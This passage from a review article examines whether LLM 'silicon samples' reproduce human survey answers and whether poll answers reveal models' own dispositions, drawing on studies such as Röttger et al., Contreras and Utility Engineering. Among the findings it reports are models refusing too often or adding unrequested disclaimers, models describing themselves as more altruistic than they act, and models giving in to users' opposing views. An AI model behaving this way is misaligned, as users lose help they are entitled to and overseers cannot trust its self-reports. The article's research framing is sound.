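Within a country, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the matching individuals. The median correlation was at most 0.03, whereas a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. The prompt caused part of this failure. Most questions gave the answer scale only as a range of numbers, and the model ranked countries backwards on 11 of them, mainly where higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about. Describing the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the rankings, and on a subset of 22 questions it raised the correlation for individuals from 0.01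 to 0.08. Wang used two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models might use these demographic facts better.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) included larger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models). The researchers compared each model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, while the models got 17–25% when they had to give a single answer.

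The larger models did respond to the personas' politics, but far too strongly. Americans' political views account for about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but for 60–69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. Some of this exaggeration follows from the narrow spread of answers that Bisbee and colleagues found. If all simulated conservatives give one answer and all simulated liberals another, politics explains all of the variation, even when the real groups differ only slightly. A company or campaign that used these samples to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases.

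Asking the models for percentages instead of a single answer made the totals much more accurate. On the US survey, the divergence from the public's answers fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). So the same models can estimate a population's answers well even though they predict individual members' answers poorly.

### Interviews, fine-tuning and narrower uses

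Defenders of simulation can reply that demographics are a poor guide to anyone's opinions, so the personas need better information. Park and colleagues built theirs from two-hour interviews with Americans. By Wang's account, the simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 82–86% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their own answers, for instance, a score of 85% means that the model matches 68% of them. This is much better than demographic personas achieve, and it can extend an interview to new questions, but researchers must still find and interview each person first. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can predict individuals accurately and still get wrong how attitudes are related across the sample.

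A person's other survey answers are cheaper to collect than an interview. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 28 answers from each respondent to a Taiwanese election survey, along with five background facts and the population's overall answer shares. The models predicted each respondent's answers to 14 other questions.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
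|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on background facts only | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 respondents | 58.3% |

Background facts were almost no help even to a method trained on the survey, which supports the defenders' point. Qwen scored about halfway between the simplest guess and a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, without being trained on any respondents' answers. Its answers also varied slightly more than the random forest's, so language models aren't the only method whose answers vary too little. But on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the language models scored 23% on average, while the random forest scored 56%.

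Researchers can also train a model further on the answers or writing of the people it should imitate. Wang reports that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey data and got closer to real answer distributions, though the models did worse on questions the training hadn't covered. Williams and colleagues tested a model that others had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by different groups, such as Germans or conservatives. It matched the groups' answer totals better than persona prompts did, but it was slightly worse at reproducing which answers go together, and neither method came close to the human pattern.

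Some researchers would limit silicon samples to preparing human surveys. Argyle and colleagues suggest using them to try out question wordings and decide which relationships to study, and their word-list study cost only $29 to run on GPT-3. A rough answer may be enough for these uses, since people will answer the final survey. But preparing a survey also includes choosing a sample size, and using the simulated data for that gave 16 people instead of 129.

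Pilots can also miss what a survey would have found. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) had five AI systems simulate a survey of 420 Silicon Valley software workers. Many of the survey's questions had not appeared in earlier surveys. The systems gave plausible answers that resembled one another but did not reproduce the survey's counterintuitive findings. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Miklian and colleagues recommend using simulated answers before or after fieldwork to identify the conventional wisdom about a group, which researchers can then compare with what its members say.

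Using only overall averages avoids the worst errors. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave moderately accurate averages for Singapore, though it still understated how much opinions varied. But researchers can't tell how accurate an average is without human answers to compare it with. Bisbee and colleagues found that their method often did worse on other questions and in other countries, so accuracy on one survey doesn't guarantee accuracy on the next. Checking is hardest for new questions and hard-to-reach groups, where silicon samples would save the most work but researchers have the least human data.

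## What the answers show about the model itself

Default answers seem to be better evidence of a model's own tendencies than persona answers, because nobody has told the model whom to imitate. But researchers disagree about how to interpret even default answers.

### Three readings of one answer

If a model answers that gun laws should be stricter, the answer could reflect the opinions of the people who wrote the training text, rated the model's replies or designed its training. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but say that models only reflect these people's opinions and have none of their own.

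The answer could also be a prediction of what some person would say. Argyle and colleagues argue that a language model contains many biases and that the prompt selects among them. On this reading, a default answer is what the model produces when the prompt gives few clues about who is speaking.

Finally, the answer could show a disposition, meaning a stable tendency that appears across wordings, answer formats and tasks. A model disposed towards stricter gun laws should also favour them when it writes an essay or advises a voter. This interpretation matters most to anyone worried about a chatbot's influence, since few users ask chatbots survey questions.

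A model's answers can show both a disposition of its own and the influence of its raters, because the raters may have given it a lasting tendency, much as parents do with children. The view that a model only predicts what speakers would say is a more serious challenge to the idea that it has a disposition. If that view is right, the model's answer should change whenever the prompt suggests a different speaker, and no single answer would tell us much about the next one.

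Durmus and colleagues suggest that models may need their own tests because surveys made for people may not be valid for models. A poll answer should count as evidence of a model's disposition only if it agrees with what the model writes, stays the same when the question is reworded, appears in open-ended replies and predicts what the model does in other tasks.

### Option letters and written answers

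The main 2023 results came from the probabilities of option letters, but users read the text a model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared letter probabilities with written replies on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. The researchers put each question to six chat models ten times with the options shuffled. They took the most probable letter as one answer and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in the written reply.

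Llama 2 7B Chat's written answer differed from the answer with the highest letter probability 66.2% of the time. For the 70B version, the two differed 13.3% of the time. Refusals explained part of the mismatch. The 7B model declined to answer about half of the questions in writing, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found refusal rates as low as 1–2% from letter probabilities. The two studies used different models, so the method may not explain the whole difference in refusal rates.

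The letters also depended heavily on the example in the prompt. When the prompt illustrated the format with "Answer: C", the 70B model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, though its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, moving the options changed the written answers less than the letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust, except in a model whose letters and text agreed.

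Many of the 2025 and 2026 studies avoid this problem by counting written replies, but recording only the chosen option can still lose information. When Durmus and colleagues asked about sex between unmarried adults, their model chose "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. A table of answers would record the choice as an opinion and omit the disclaimer.

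### Rewording and open-ended replies

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested whether models' answers change when the question is reworded. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They asked about each proposition in ten wordings, for example replacing "your opinion" with "your view". Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view".

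Both models stayed in the quiz's left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. These results are therefore much better evidence of a broad lean than of any particular answer.

The researchers then replaced the multiple-choice options with requests for a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast statement that took a clear stance on each proposition, and had GPT-4 classify the results. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the open-ended one, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way. This suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed with propositions on any topic. But it also changed their apparent politics, since most of the changes on economic questions were from left to right.

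Both versions pressed the model to choose an option. Without that pressure, four of ten models never chose one. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the replies that didn't choose an option. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. GPT-4 rarely chose an option even when the prompt said that the user would lose their job if it didn't. If a model usually presents both sides, a forced answer doesn't show how it would respond to users.

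*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar instability in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the option's text often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and five models rated which letter they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed preferences on three. An applicant and a manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, although Khan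 and colleagues consider these roles trivial variations. It is harder to see why asking for reasons should change the preferences.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that recent models usually repeat the same answer when asked the same question many times, so in that respect they seem steadier than older ones. But Törnberg and Schimmel reversed the models' partisan lean by changing who seemed to be asking, as we would expect on the prediction reading.

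### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Even if a model always gives the same answer, that answer might not predict anything else the model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks that psychologists use to study behaviour. One task measured risk-taking with a game in which the model chose how many cards to turn over and lost points for bad cards. Another tested whether the model would change its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the question again with a user's opposing opinion.

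Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, clearly beat chance. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to the user.

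Human personality traits may be the wrong categories for a language model, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 questions about chatbot behavior, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras asked every question 30 times and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' replies. The models' self-descriptions were highly consistent, with reliability of at least 0.93 out of 1, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. The main exception was wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40.

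Models can also describe themselves too favourably. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found that models described themselves as altruistic 77.5% of the time but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time.

Even when a model's self-descriptions predict its behaviour, they may not contain any knowledge specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with what they did. A model's answers about itself scored 0.24 as predictions of its behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35 as predictions of the same behaviour. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well as asking it about itself. The self-descriptions seem to be descriptions of how AI assistants usually behave.

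These questionnaires ask about habits and traits, so they don't show whether answers about politics predict political behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by measuring which entities models preferred and then looking for effects on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that those preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

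### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models do have values in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. They used forced choices rather than poll questions. Their prompt describes two states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asks the model to reply "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer.

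To test a model's coherence, researchers compare its choices with one another rather than with people's answers, so a model could score perfectly while resembling no human population. The test also leaves out the middle option that poll questions often include.

Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models, swapping the order of the options to offset any preference for a letter. They then gave each outcome an average score μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible. The probability of choosing x over y is

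P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average score of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such scores predict choices left out of the fitting, the more the model behaves as if it had a single ranking.

Larger models fitted this description better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of them. The researchers could also estimate the scores from the models' internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

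This is much stronger evidence of structure than the quiz results, and a model that answered at random or by option letter couldn't produce it. But it doesn't rule out the prediction reading, because a model that always predicted one consistent character's choices would also have few cycles, and its activations could encode that character's ranking.

The lack of a neutral option has drawn more criticism. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, once on a four-point scale and once on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o's answers on the four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time.

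Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this result. They note that a model may deny valuing one population over another when asked outright, but argue that its pattern of choices still reveals a ranking. Both findings can be true, because the forced choices show which way GPT-4o leans when it can't abstain. That lean could matter if someone used the model to rank aid applications, but it's misleading to call it the model's view of human worth when the model chooses equality whenever it can.

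Critics also question whether the rankings affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences between descriptions, not choices with consequences. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect other behavior in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first reproduced the coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. AI judges compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcome.

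| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse essays, and the judges could tell the difference, but offering an outcome the model ranked high did not reliably change the quality. In a LessWrong discussion, *do llms have desires*, a commenter suggested that the prompts may not have conveyed the stakes, but acknowledged that it's hard to put human lives at stake in a realistic essay task. The reply was that more explicit prompts would tell the models what the researchers wanted, and that other teams can try other tasks.

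Another possible explanation is that a model trained to do every job well works equally hard for any harmless cause but still follows its ranking of causes when asked to choose between them. The donation advice in the study by Slama and colleagues fits this explanation. Preferences that predict a model's recommendations but not its effort could still matter in a chatbot that advises millions of people.

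### What the four core studies allow

The OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA studies used multiple-choice questions to measure the default leans of particular model versions. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether such results carry over to open-ended use, though they cite other work that found a liberal lean in other settings. The two studies therefore give a reason to look for a disposition but don't establish that the models have one.

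A model that leans the same way as a group may not share the group's other opinions. If we know that a person is a liberal graduate, we can guess many of their other opinions and perhaps how they vote, but those guesses rely on research about people. Text-davinci-003 was close to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion, so using liberals' opinions to predict its views on religion would have led to errors.

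Argyle et al. and Bisbee et al. tested how models answer when told to imitate particular people, so their results are weak evidence of how models answer by default. Suppose a model supports a policy 80% of the time by default, 95% when told to answer as a liberal and 30% when told to answer as a conservative. The conservative prompt overrides the model's lean, but a user who gives no persona still gets 80% support. Similarly, when GPT-3.5 answered as Democrats in Bisbee et al.'s study, it exaggerated their hostility towards conservatives. This shows how GPT-3.5 portrayed Democrats, but not that it was hostile to conservatives when it answered without a persona.
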